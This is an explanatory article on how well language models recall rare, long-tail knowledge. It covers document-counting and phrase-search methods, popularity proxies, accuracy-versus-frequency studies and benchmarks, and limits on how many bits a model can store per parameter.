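# Measuring how language models generalize to knowledge that is rarely discussed online

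## What rare knowledge is and how its frequency is estimated

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next word is and choosing one. This lets it answer questions, write programs and translate. Models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini learned most of this ability from text on the web, which covers some subjects far more than others. Millions of pages mention Paris, while a village clinic or a forgotten programming language may have one page or none. Rare knowledge means the facts and skills that the web covers little or not at all. Researchers want to know whether models remember this knowledge and whether they can work it out from more common material. They first need to know how rare a given item was in the text a model learned from.

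Learning starts with pretraining, in which developers have the model guess each next word in a very large body of text, the pretraining data. After each batch of guesses, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the right words slightly more likely. Parameters are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The model stores what it retains about both Paris and the clinic in these same numbers, not in a separate table of facts, but training has adjusted them far more often on text about Paris.

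According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), language models are usually trained on 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The main source is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion pages every month. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. Developers generally remove duplicate pages and unwanted content, such as hate speech, before training.

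Researchers test what a model has retained by asking it closed-book questions, which it must answer from memory, without documents or a search engine. The results reveal little about an assistant that can look things up, but they isolate what the model learned in pretraining.

### How unevenly text covers the world

When words, people or topics are ranked by how often text mentions them, their counts usually follow a power law, also known as Zipf's law. The item at rank k has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α, where the exponent α sets how steeply the curve drops. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) traces the study of these curves to Vilfredo Pareto in 1896 and George Zipf in 1949. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated an exponent of 1.23 for scholarly topics, using 65,026 concepts from OpenAlex, an open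 catalog of research.

Suppose a list holds 65,000 concepts and the most common appears in a million documents. With an exponent of 1.23, the tenth concept appears in about 59,000 documents, the hundredth in 3,500, the thousandth in 200, the ten-thousandth in 12 and the last in one. The ten most common concepts account for a little over half of mentions. The 55,000 concepts below rank 10,000 make up 85% of the list but account for only about 4% of mentions. These many concepts with few mentions each form the long tail. The real tail is probably thinner than in this example, because Smith and colleagues found exponents of 3 to 4 among niche topics.

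Citations of scientific papers are similarly skewed. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.92 million papers and found a median of 7 citations. About 37% had two citations or fewer, and 178 had more than 4,096.

Researchers have no agreed frequency cutoff for long-tail knowledge. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the strictest one, counting only entities that appear exactly once in the entire training text. Other researchers use the lowest-ranked items in whatever list they have. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) reviewed the literature in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and found no agreed definition. They treat low frequency as necessary for rare knowledge but not sufficient to describe it, and they classify such knowledge by the source of its scarcity: small languages and dialects, cultures with little presence online, specialized trades and professions,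 and time, meaning both events after a model's training and a past that nobody digitized.

### Facts, skills and what nobody wrote down

What one can expect of a model depends more on whether a rare fact is arbitrary or can be inferred from other knowledge. General knowledge about music does not imply that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, so a model can know this only if it has retained the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, presents a test of 2,150 such facts from Wikipedia, which excludes any candidate that a model could guess from the surrounding text. The filter is necessary because many facts are only partly arbitrary. For instance, a person's name often suggests a likely country of birth.

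In other cases the skill is common and only the material is unusual. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gives models 80 ordinary programming problems to solve in languages that hobbyists designed to be awkward. One of them, Brainfuck, has eight commands that operate on a strip of memory cells. Brainfuck can compute anything Python can, and the prompt includes the language's documentation, so a model that has learned to sort a list in Python has, in principle, what it needs to sort one in Brainfuck. Whether the skill carries over has to be tested. It is also unclear whether to count the frequency of Brainfuck programs or of all programs that sort lists.

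People use some knowledge daily but seldom write it down. Badhe and colleagues mention diagnostic routines, legal procedures, technical practices and old crafts. A procedure that thousands of nurses carry out every shift may rarely appear in text. Counting documents will show that little is written about it, but not how much there is to know. Tests rarely cover such knowledge either, because people who write questions with checkable answers usually take the answers from documents. Nearly all the measurements that follow therefore concern written facts.

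### Counting documents about Dante and Florence

The most direct measure of a fact's rarity is the number of training documents that state it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, built a pipeline that approximates this number. Their example is the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, and the answer is Florence.

The pipeline used by Kandpal and colleagues first runs an entity linker over the pretraining data. An entity linker finds names in text and matches each one to an entry in a reference database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" are linked to the same poet. For every entity, the pipeline stores a list of the documents that mention it. It then runs the linker over each question together with all its accepted answers, which for a question about Dante might be Florence, City of Florence and Italy. The most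 common entity among the answers becomes the answer entity. Among the entities in the question, the pipeline keeps the one that shares the most documents with the answer entity. The number of documents that mention both entities, here Dante and Florence, is the question's relevant document count. Kandpal and colleagues processed 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores, and matched it to two large sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

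This method counts documents that name both entities, whether or not they state the fact that links them. A document that names Dante and Florence probably says that he was born there, but it may only announce a lecture on Dante at a Florentine university. To check how often counted documents contain the fact, the researchers drew 300 TriviaQA questions and read one randomly chosen counted document for each. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, 27% were partly relevant, and 40% were of no use. For example, one question asks which New York building by a certain architect was the world's tallest brick building in 1930. A page that names him as the architect of the Chrysler Building but doesn't mention that it is brick is partly relevant.

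Such errors average out across thousands of questions, and the counts do track how well models answer. The counts are less reliable for a single rare fact. If the same rates hold at low counts, only about three of 10 documents counted as relevant answer the question, and a count of 1 more often than not means that no document does.

Counting documents that mention Dante alone, or Florence alone, would take less computation, and each of these simpler counts also correlates with accuracy over the full set of questions. Kandpal and colleagues found, however, that the correlation disappears for questions whose two entities share fewer than five documents. The simpler counts correlate with accuracy overall only because frequently mentioned names tend to occur together with many other names. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of a town that weather, sports and transit pages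 mention constantly, while its founding year typically appears only in a single history section of its Wikipedia article. A well-known town's founding year can thus be mentioned very rarely, which a measure of the town's fame would not show.

The pipeline also discards every question with a count of zero, on the assumption that the linker probably made a mistake, so the study excludes any fact that the text really lacks. The check of 300 documents also could not show how many relevant documents the linker had overlooked. The linker could miss mentions because a page about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may later call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team".

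*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) finds passages that mention an entity by combining hyperlinks and an entity linker with a coreference program, which works out what a phrase like "the team" refers to. On English Wikipedia, this method outperformed searches for the name itself on 66% to 80% of entities. More than 97% of the passages it returned were correct, even when it returned many, while the figure for name searches fell as low as 27%. The obstacle to using it on larger corpora is computing time. Annotating 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, annotating the 7.4 trillion tokens behind OLMo 3, a model whose full training text is public, would take about 28 years on the same hardware.

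Names cause another difficulty, because a model may recall a fact under one name but not under another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) tested 13 models on the same questions with the subject under different names, such as Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento, and the outcomes often changed. Accuracy correlated with both the frequency of the particular name and the person's frequency under all names combined. A count of one name therefore leaves out some of what the model has read about the person, but adding the other names overstates how much of that reading the model can use for a given question.

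### Searching trillions of words for a phrase

Entity linking prepares a text collection for one type of query. Phrase search is more general and, once the index is built, far faster. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) made phrase search practical at the scale of pretraining data by using a data structure called a suffix array.

The toy text "aabaca" shows how the index counts occurrences. The text from each position to the end gives aabaca, abaca, baca, aca, ca and a, which sort alphabetically into a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca. Endings that start with the same letters are now next to each other, so counting "a" requires finding only the first and last lines that begin with it. These are lines 1 and 4, so "a" occurs four times. A search that halves the list at each step finds each boundary in about 40 steps, even in a list of a trillion lines. The index stores the positions rather than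 the endings themselves, and together with the text it takes 7 bytes per token.

Infini-gram counts the occurrences of a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues indexed four open collections (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4) with 5 trillion tokens in total. Users can also search for documents that contain two given phrases, which gives a rough count of relevant documents without entity linking.

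*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) switched to a compressed index that takes up 44% as much space as the text. The index covers 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl snapshots of the web from early 2025. Because of the compression, searches find only exact matches, including capitalization, and looking for two separate phrases in one document is impractical.

Exact search misses paraphrases and translations. A query for "Dante was born in Florence" does not find "Florence, the birthplace of Dante" or "Dante nacque a Firenze", although a multilingual model may have learned the fact from either. Counts can also be very sensitive to capitalization and punctuation, as Zhong and colleagues found when they looked up 6,048 papers by title and first author. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that the text lacks the fact.

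*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches text for approximate matches. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses, so it can find phrases in which a word differs, is missing or has been added. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, and it found test questions in training text that exact search had missed. Approximate matching is less suited to counting facts. The program gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62, which is reasonable for the phrases but doesn't help in finding out who won gold. It also keeps to the word order of the query and works within one language at a time, so it would probably still miss the sentence about Dante's birthplace and would certainly miss the Italian one.

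### Stand-ins for data that nobody outside can see

These tools work on published training text. The companies behind the strongest models do not publish theirs, so researchers use a frequency proxy, a public number that measures something else but that they hope rises and falls with the count in the unpublished text.

The most popular proxy is the number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page. Calderon and colleagues, for example, use it to separate well-known facts from obscure ones in closed models. *Wikipedia Page View Reflects Web Search Trend* (2015) found that page views closely track web searches, with a correlation of 0.92 over time for the actress Anne Hathaway. But page views measure what people want to read, which can differ from how much text exists about a subject. A scandal can bring a minor politician a million readers in a week, while a beetle species can appear in hundreds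 of database pages that hardly anyone opens.

OLMo makes it possible to measure how much page views differ from mention counts in a model's training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text with infini-gram and counted mentions of people, places, organizations, artworks and products. They first used a model to remove ambiguous names such as "us", a recorded alias of the United States that would match almost every page in English. From 5,000 entities of each type, they kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, and compared the counts with page views.

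Other papers have run smaller checks. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views with mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, and *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) compared popularity scores for 525 concepts with counts from the Pile. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared a different proxy, the number of statements about an entity in the database Wikidata, with counts from Dolma. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means both measures put the items in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

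| Proxy and text | Source | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Page views, OLMo 3 training text, all chosen entities | Mozafari and colleagues | 0.76 |
| Page views, same text, most-mentioned entities only | Mozafari and colleagues | 0.41 |
| Page views, same text, least-mentioned entities only | Mozafari and colleagues | 0.10 |
| Page views, 200,000 Wikipedia articles | *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* | 0.35 |
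| Popularity scores, the Pile | *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* | 0.81 |
| Wikidata statements, Dolma | *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* | 0.26 |

Part of the fall from 0.76 to 0.10 is an effect of the selection. The full set combines the top and bottom of each list and leaves out the middle, and almost any crude measure can tell two such groups apart. Within one group the differences are smaller, so every correlation drops. It is fairer to compare 0.41 for common entities with 0.10 for rare ones, and this still suggests that page views are a worse measure for rare entities. Some of that gap may come from errors in the counts, because a single mention of a namesake can greatly distort a count of five. Either way, page views can separate famous people from obscure ones, but they are little help in determining which of two obscure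 people is rarer.

Counting documents in Common Crawl or an open collection is a more direct measure because it counts text, but that text is not the same as the model's training data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses such counts and cautions that the mix of sources and the sampling differ from model to model. Kandpal and colleagues found that relevant document counts from five collections agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. But TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, so this agreement is little help in judging whether a fact with three documents in one collection has three or thirty in another. For GPT-3, whose training data is secret, the same researchers scaled up counts from a much smaller open collection, so any fact missing from that collection still has a count of zero.

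Researchers usually estimate how often an academic subject is discussed by counting publications on it. Smith and colleagues used the number of works OpenAlex lists for each topic, which ranged from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas. They acknowledge that this number doesn't show how often any single fact appears, since a thousand papers may all repeat one finding or each report a different one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out that structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals and leave few traces online, while artificial intelligence researchers post nearly everything for free. The same number of papers in each field may therefore yield different amounts of text that a web crawler can read.

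Citation counts can also be used to estimate how often a single paper is discussed online. Zhong and colleagues compared them with Google hits and with two open text collections, and the averages rose with citations in all three comparisons. Titles made of ordinary words inflated the Google counts. An uncited item titled "Is this tragic or comic" returned 49.3 million hits. The researchers therefore removed the fifth of papers with the most hits in every citation band before drawing the curve. Citations also keep accumulating after a model has finished training, so a paper that became famous last year looks common by this measure even though it may have been obscure in the model's training text.

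For programming languages, researchers count public GitHub repositories. Sharma and Chopra counted those whose owners had tagged them with a language's name, and found 684,596 for Python and 2,028 for Brainfuck. Tags are optional, so these counts are too low. Sharma and Chopra argue that they are low by the same proportion for every language, so the ratios still hold, but this is an assumption. Hobbyists may well be more likely to tag a Brainfuck project than professionals are to tag a Python one. A repository tagged Brainfuck may also contain an interpreter written in C and very little Brainfuck. Counting repositories also doesn't account for their size, which can range from ten lines to a million.

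Even a perfect count of how often a fact appears on the public web would not account for how developers later filter and repeat the text. A press release on 500 sites counts 500 times in a raw crawl but perhaps once after duplicates are removed, and a filter that favors pages resembling edited prose will tend to discard the forum post with the only known fix for an old machine. Repetition instead increases how often a fact appears in training. Gottesman and colleagues trained versions of their models on one, two, four and six passes through the same Wikipedia text, so a fact on a single page appeared six times in the last version's training. Commercial developers may also give trusted sources extra passes without saying which sources they repeat.

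Synthetic training data, which is text written by a model to train other models, is even harder to account for. It includes paraphrases of web pages and exercises with worked solutions. A developer can use a model to restate a fact from one page in hundreds of ways, or to write as many practice programs as the developer is willing to generate and check in a language with almost no public code. Sharma and Chopra consider this unlikely for the languages they tested, because nobody earns money with Brainfuck. But a published benchmark that models fail gives developers a reason to produce such data.

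## How accuracy on facts rises with their frequency

Language models answer questions about widely covered facts correctly far more often than questions about rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues measured the difference by comparing their document counts with answers from GPT-Neo models (125 million to 20 billion parameters), BLOOM models (560 million to 176 billion) and GPT-3 models. GPT-Neo and BLOOM were trained on published text, so the researchers could count documents in the actual training text. They had only estimated counts for GPT-3 and reported those results separately.

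The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google. Each prompt showed the model four questions with answers and then a new question to answer. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one on the accepted list. The researchers grouped the questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and averaged accuracy within each group.

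BLOOM-176B, the largest model with exact document counts, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when they had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when they had about 10,000. Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents for every model family and on both sets of questions. Accuracy also depended on model size. On TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

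### Equal gains from ever more data

The same pattern appears in models that connect pictures with words. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied ten versions of CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, and 24 models that generate pictures from text. Developers often describe such models as "zero-shot", meaning that they handle concepts they weren't specifically trained on. The researchers suspected that most of these concepts had in fact appeared in the training data.

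One study covered 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, such as goldfish, abbey and brushing teeth. It counted how many image-caption pairs in five training collections contained each concept, using a word search for the captions and a separate model to tag the images. Both checks were necessary because, in 5% to 36% of pairs, the caption and the image had no concept in common. The scores of models trained on these collections rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, whether the task was to name what a picture shows, find the picture that fits a caption or generate a picture. Some graphs dipped slightly at the most common concepts.

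Udandarao and colleagues tested whether the trend arises only because common concepts also have more training images that resemble the test images. From a collection of 200 million images, they removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. A model trained on the rest did much worse overall, but its scores still rose with frequency along a straight line. So did the scores of models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts.

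If accuracy rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, it is roughly a + b·log₁₀(n), where n is the number of documents or images, a is the accuracy when there is only one, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. Treating BLOOM-176B's rise on TriviaQA as such a line gives a b of about 10, since the model gained about 30 percentage points over three tenfold increases. A 10-point gain then takes 90 more documents when starting from 10, but 9,000 more when starting from 1,000. In general, a gain of g points requires multiplying the count by 10^(g/b), which is why Udandarao and colleagues write of exponentially more data.

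The formula implies that each added document raises accuracy more for rare facts than for common ones. An eleventh document adds about 0.4 points to the average accuracy for facts of that frequency, while document number 1,001 adds about 0.004. But developers usually add text in bulk, which multiplies the counts of common and rare facts alike. A training collection five times as large would add only about 7 points, since the base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7. Kandpal and colleagues likewise expected only small gains from a fivefold increase.

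They also expected little from more varied sources, because facts that are rare in one of their five text collections tend to be rare in the others. Udandarao and colleagues found the same for image collections, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97. But a fact missing from general web text may be common in a specialized collection, such as a medical archive. Neither comparison shows what a source chosen for its rare material would add.

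The line describes averages over many facts, and a single fact need not follow it. A model might learn some facts after ten documents and others only after ten thousand. If these thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, average accuracy rises in a straight line on that scale, even though each fact goes from unknown to known in one step. The line must eventually flatten, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

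Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from the 290 rarest concepts across their collections, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty versions of CLIP scored up to 20 points lower on its 130,000 pictures than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. Rarity may not be the only reason, since telling a tropical kingbird from its close relatives is hard even for people who have seen many birds. Among larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was narrowing.

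### Whether rare questions are simply harder

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models score lower on rare facts because the questions about them are harder, for example because they are badly worded or have disputed answers. They took questions from Natural Questions that five people had answered and scored one person's answer against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where models were least accurate.

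However, these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison measures reading rather than memory. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that rare subjects have shorter articles, which are easier to search, and that questions about them more often ask for one simple fact. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern as people when the prompt included the paragraph with the answer.

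The comparison therefore answers only part of the objection. It makes unclear questions or unusually bad answer keys an unlikely explanation, but the answers to rare questions may still be harder to remember or guess. A model that guesses London as the birthplace of a famous British actor will sometimes be right, while an obscure poet may come from a village whose name rarely appears in the training text. People answering from memory would presumably also do worse on obscure facts. A better test keeps the question the same and changes the training text.

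### Training again with different text

Kandpal and colleagues ran such a test with a model of 4.8 billion parameters. They first trained it on C4, a filtered English crawl of the web. They then drew 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of C4, and trained a new copy of the model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two differed little on questions that had few.

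The small difference at the rare end does not show that those documents were useless, because the original model already did poorly on these questions and had little accuracy to lose. If it answered 10 of 100 questions correctly, deleting the documents could lower its accuracy by at most 10 points, and chance alone can shift a result from 100 questions by several points. Many of the deleted documents also named both entities without stating the fact. The experiment is therefore good evidence that text about common facts causes models to learn them, but it provides little evidence about rare facts.

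The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, because it had less text. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that this made it slightly worse overall. They looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training affects accuracy on those questions too. Comparing the two models on other questions would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy was general.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) included this comparison in a more targeted experiment. The researchers took saved versions of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, from early in training and repeated a short stretch of training with some documents swapped for others. The test facts were simple relations, such as Paris being the capital of France, and the models chose each answer from a list. The researchers selected facts that a model had first got right at the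 end of the original stretch, to see whether changing the documents would prevent this.

Nadkarni and colleagues first replaced the documents that named both the subject and the answer of the targeted facts. These documents made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the stretch of training data. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always choosing the most common answer for that type of question. When they replaced every document that named either the subject or the answer, 17% to 44% of the stretch, the models completely stopped learning these facts. In another run, they moved documents naming both from later in training to an earlier point, and the models learned many of the corresponding facts sooner. Accuracy on all other facts barely changed, so the swaps had not damaged the models in general.

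Documents that name both entities therefore cause some but not all of the learning. Nadkarni and colleagues mention that a model may have read about the fact earlier in training, or may connect Paris with France through a chain of other documents. A count of relevant documents leaves out these indirect sources. Like the earlier retraining test, this experiment is most informative about common facts, because the models learned these facts in the first few thousand steps and only had to recognize the answers.

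Kandpal and colleagues could not measure accuracy on facts missing from the training text, because they discarded questions with a count of zero. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) kept such questions. It used nanochat, a family of small models trained on an open collection of educational web pages. For each question, it retrieved the 100 pages that best matched, kept those that contained the answer, and used another model to check whether each page answered the question. This excludes pages that only mention the right names, but it can miss relevant pages outside the first 100.

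On Natural Questions, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters exactly matched the accepted answer for about 20% of the questions with at least one confirmed page, and for 0.8% of those for which Gu and colleagues had found none. Among questions with confirmed pages, models of this size and slightly larger were more than twice as accurate with over 50 pages as with 1 to 5. The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such rise, because they answered at most about 1% of questions correctly, too few for frequency to make much difference.

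### Questions sorted by popularity

Counting documents requires access to the training text, but anyone can ask a closed model about subjects of known popularity. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata statements, to test models this way. The questions cover 16 types of fact, such as a person's place of birth or a film's director. The paper measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views.

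GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, and GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the strongest version of GPT-3 scored 19%, and GPT-Neo scored 16% with 20 billion parameters and 15% with 6 billion.

Some of these correct answers were probably guesses. Models did well on questions about which country something is in, and their accuracy hardly changed with popularity, since a name often hints at a country. "Red" is a reasonable guess for many questions about color. A director's name is much harder to guess, and accuracy on questions about directors rose clearly with page views. Accuracy on the least popular questions may therefore overstate how many obscure facts the models had memorized.

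The correlation between popularity and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model to about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3. These correlations look weak next to BLOOM's curve because they are calculated from single questions, each either right or wrong, while the curve shows averages over large groups of questions. Popularity helps predict a model's accuracy across a thousand questions, but it is a poor predictor of whether the model will answer a particular one correctly.

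Page views are also an imperfect measure of how familiar a model is with a subject. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probability that 22 models assigned to each subject's name. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. This is a reasonable match, but the comparison covered only the subjects' names, not facts about the subjects.

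Gottesman and colleagues found that accuracy on PopQA tracked the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer more closely than it tracked page views. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, answered only 13.9% of PopQA correctly overall, but 74% of the questions whose subject and answer often appear together in Wikipedia. SmolLM-1.7B, a slightly larger model, scored 14.9% overall and 73% on those questions. The overall scores are low mainly because PopQA contains so many rare facts.

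*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 18,171 questions about movies, books, academic research and general subjects. Within each area, the researchers ranked the subjects by votes, views or a similar number and divided the list into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. The movie head has 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail more than 7.5 million. They drew equal numbers of questions from each part and let models answer "unsure". ChatGPT graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 98% of a sample of 840.

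GPT-4 had the best overall score of the 16 models, at 30.9%. It answered 40.3% of head questions correctly, 33.4% of torso questions and 19.0% of tail questions. The overall score depends on the questions being split equally among these three groups. For movies, GPT-4 scored 59.3% on the head and 10.9% on the tail. Over 99.9% of movies are in the tail, so its accuracy on a movie picked at random would be close to 11%, but it would be much higher on questions that people are likely to ask.

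Even on the most popular tenth of head questions, GPT-4 answered only 46% correctly. One likely reason is that even famous subjects have obscure facts. For example, GPT-4 wrongly named Balliol as the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, when the answer is Churchill College, Cambridge. Many pages mention Trinity, but probably few mention this link. Sun and colleagues also sorted the general questions by how common the type of fact was, and found no consistent trend across models.

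### How far newer models have moved the curve

Later models score much higher on rare subjects, but most still do worse on them than on common ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two small open models to write a text about each of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They divided the subjects into head, torso and tail in the same way as Sun and colleagues, using Wikipedia page views. The head includes the Yangtze and the Honda CR-V, and the tail includes the Pequonnock River and the Renault Avantime. A program split each text into 25 to 30 statements and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia page.

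The table lists these results alongside those of the earlier test. The figures for short questions are the share answered correctly, and the others are the share of a model's statements that Wikipedia supported.

| Material and model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions, Llama 2 70B | 16% | 13% | 6% |
| Short questions, GPT-4 | 40% | 33% | 19% |
| Texts on rivers, Llama 3 8B | 58% | 42% | 25% |
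| Texts on rivers, GPT-5 | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Texts on disasters, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Texts on disasters, GPT-5 | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Texts on car models, Llama 3 8B | 53% | 48% | 32% |
| Texts on car models, GPT-5 | 77% | 72% | 63% |

GPT-5's scores on the tail are within about 10 points of Llama 3 8B's scores on the head. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 19% on short questions, because a short question requires one particular fact, while a model writing freely can choose what to include and fill the text with safe statements.

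Part of the gap also comes from how statements are checked. A true statement about a small river counts as unsupported if the river's short Wikipedia page omits it. When Braslavski and colleagues gave the checker additional Wikipedia pages, the gap between GPT-5's head and tail scores for rivers shrank from 24 points to 13. But most of the change came from a lower score for famous rivers, which fell from 74% to 66%. More evidence should not make true statements false, so the extra pages probably led the checker to make mistakes.

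The researchers therefore also checked the river lengths in the texts against Wikidata, a comparison that requires no judgment from a model. GPT-5's typical error (root mean square) was 51 kilometers for famous rivers (the head) and 99 for obscure ones (the tail), even though famous rivers are generally longer, which leaves more room for error. This measure is also imperfect because Wikidata contains mistakes, such as listing the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long instead of 156.

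Even this tail leaves out the most obscure subjects. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, but only 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page, and only 17,783 have one that editors don't class as a stub. Braslavski and colleagues sampled from this last group, about 4% of the total, because they needed text to check the answers against. GPT-5 scored 50% on obscure rivers from this group, and its accuracy on the other 96% is probably lower.

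*Beyond Questions* (2026) measures separately how many of the known facts about a subject a model gives and what share of its statements are correct. It tested models on 600 subjects, grouped by popularity, as measured by their number of Wikidata statements. GPT-5.4 covered 34% of the known facts in both the least popular and middle groups and 47% in the most popular. But the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% in the least popular group to 62% in the most popular. It apparently made more statements about popular subjects, including more wrong ones. For DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, coverage rose with popularity from 35% to 47%, and correctness rose from 37% to 48%. Llama 4 Scout covered about 9% of the facts in every group.

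GPT-5.4's correctness fell as subjects became more common, which seems to conflict with the results on rivers, disasters and cars, where GPT-5 was less reliable on rare subjects. The models and prompts differ, and a model that includes only high-confidence facts will look reliable on obscure subjects even though it omits most of the facts. The number of Wikidata statements is also a weak proxy for frequency, which could explain why the two groups with the fewest statements had the same coverage.

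Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on their set of Wikipedia facts. They tested encoding by having a model complete a fact in its original context, and recall by asking differently worded questions about it. In the strongest models, encoding was only a few percentage points lower for rare facts than for popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points, so most of the remaining disadvantage of rare facts is in recall.

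## Why rare facts are hard to store and what model size changes

Only the strongest models encode rare facts almost as well as popular ones. Smaller models retain fewer rare facts, partly because each parameter can hold only a few bits of information. But a model with spare capacity can also fail to store a rare fact, because later training gradually erases what the model learned from a single page, and because the fact shares its parameters with many others that occur more often.

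### How much a parameter can hold

A bit is the information gained by answering a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Picking one city out of 200 equally likely ones takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this arithmetic to measure how much knowledge models store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and turned these details into short biographies. Given the lists they drew from, one person's details amount to about 47 bits. A model can't infer one detail from another, so it can reliably get them right only by storing them.

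Models trained only on biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the details of about 4 million people. The 2-bit limit hardly changed with the model's depth or width or the type of biography.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models, with 80,000 to 7 million parameters, on strings of random tokens. A model that has memorized a string assigns it a high probability p, so a compression program using the model can write the string in −log₂ p bits. The amount memorized is the number of bits this saves compared with encoding the string without the model. The researchers added strings until the total amount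 memorized stopped rising. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised the limit only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so numerical precision is not the main constraint.

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably exists because the two studies measured different things. Morris and colleagues measured how well a model predicts a string from its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li measured details attached to a name, which appeared in training in many different wordings and which the model could later use to answer questions. Their lower figure is therefore a better guide to how many usable facts a model can hold.

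Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorize only about 29 billion bits. One recent model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit for every 500 tokens. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorize particular passages until their capacity is full, then begin to replace these details with general patterns. Training favors general patterns because they help predict words on millions of pages, while the founding date of a village clinic helps on one or two.

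In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that the amount of training text a model reproduces word for word grows with the logarithm of the model's size and with the logarithm of the number of times that text appears in the training data.

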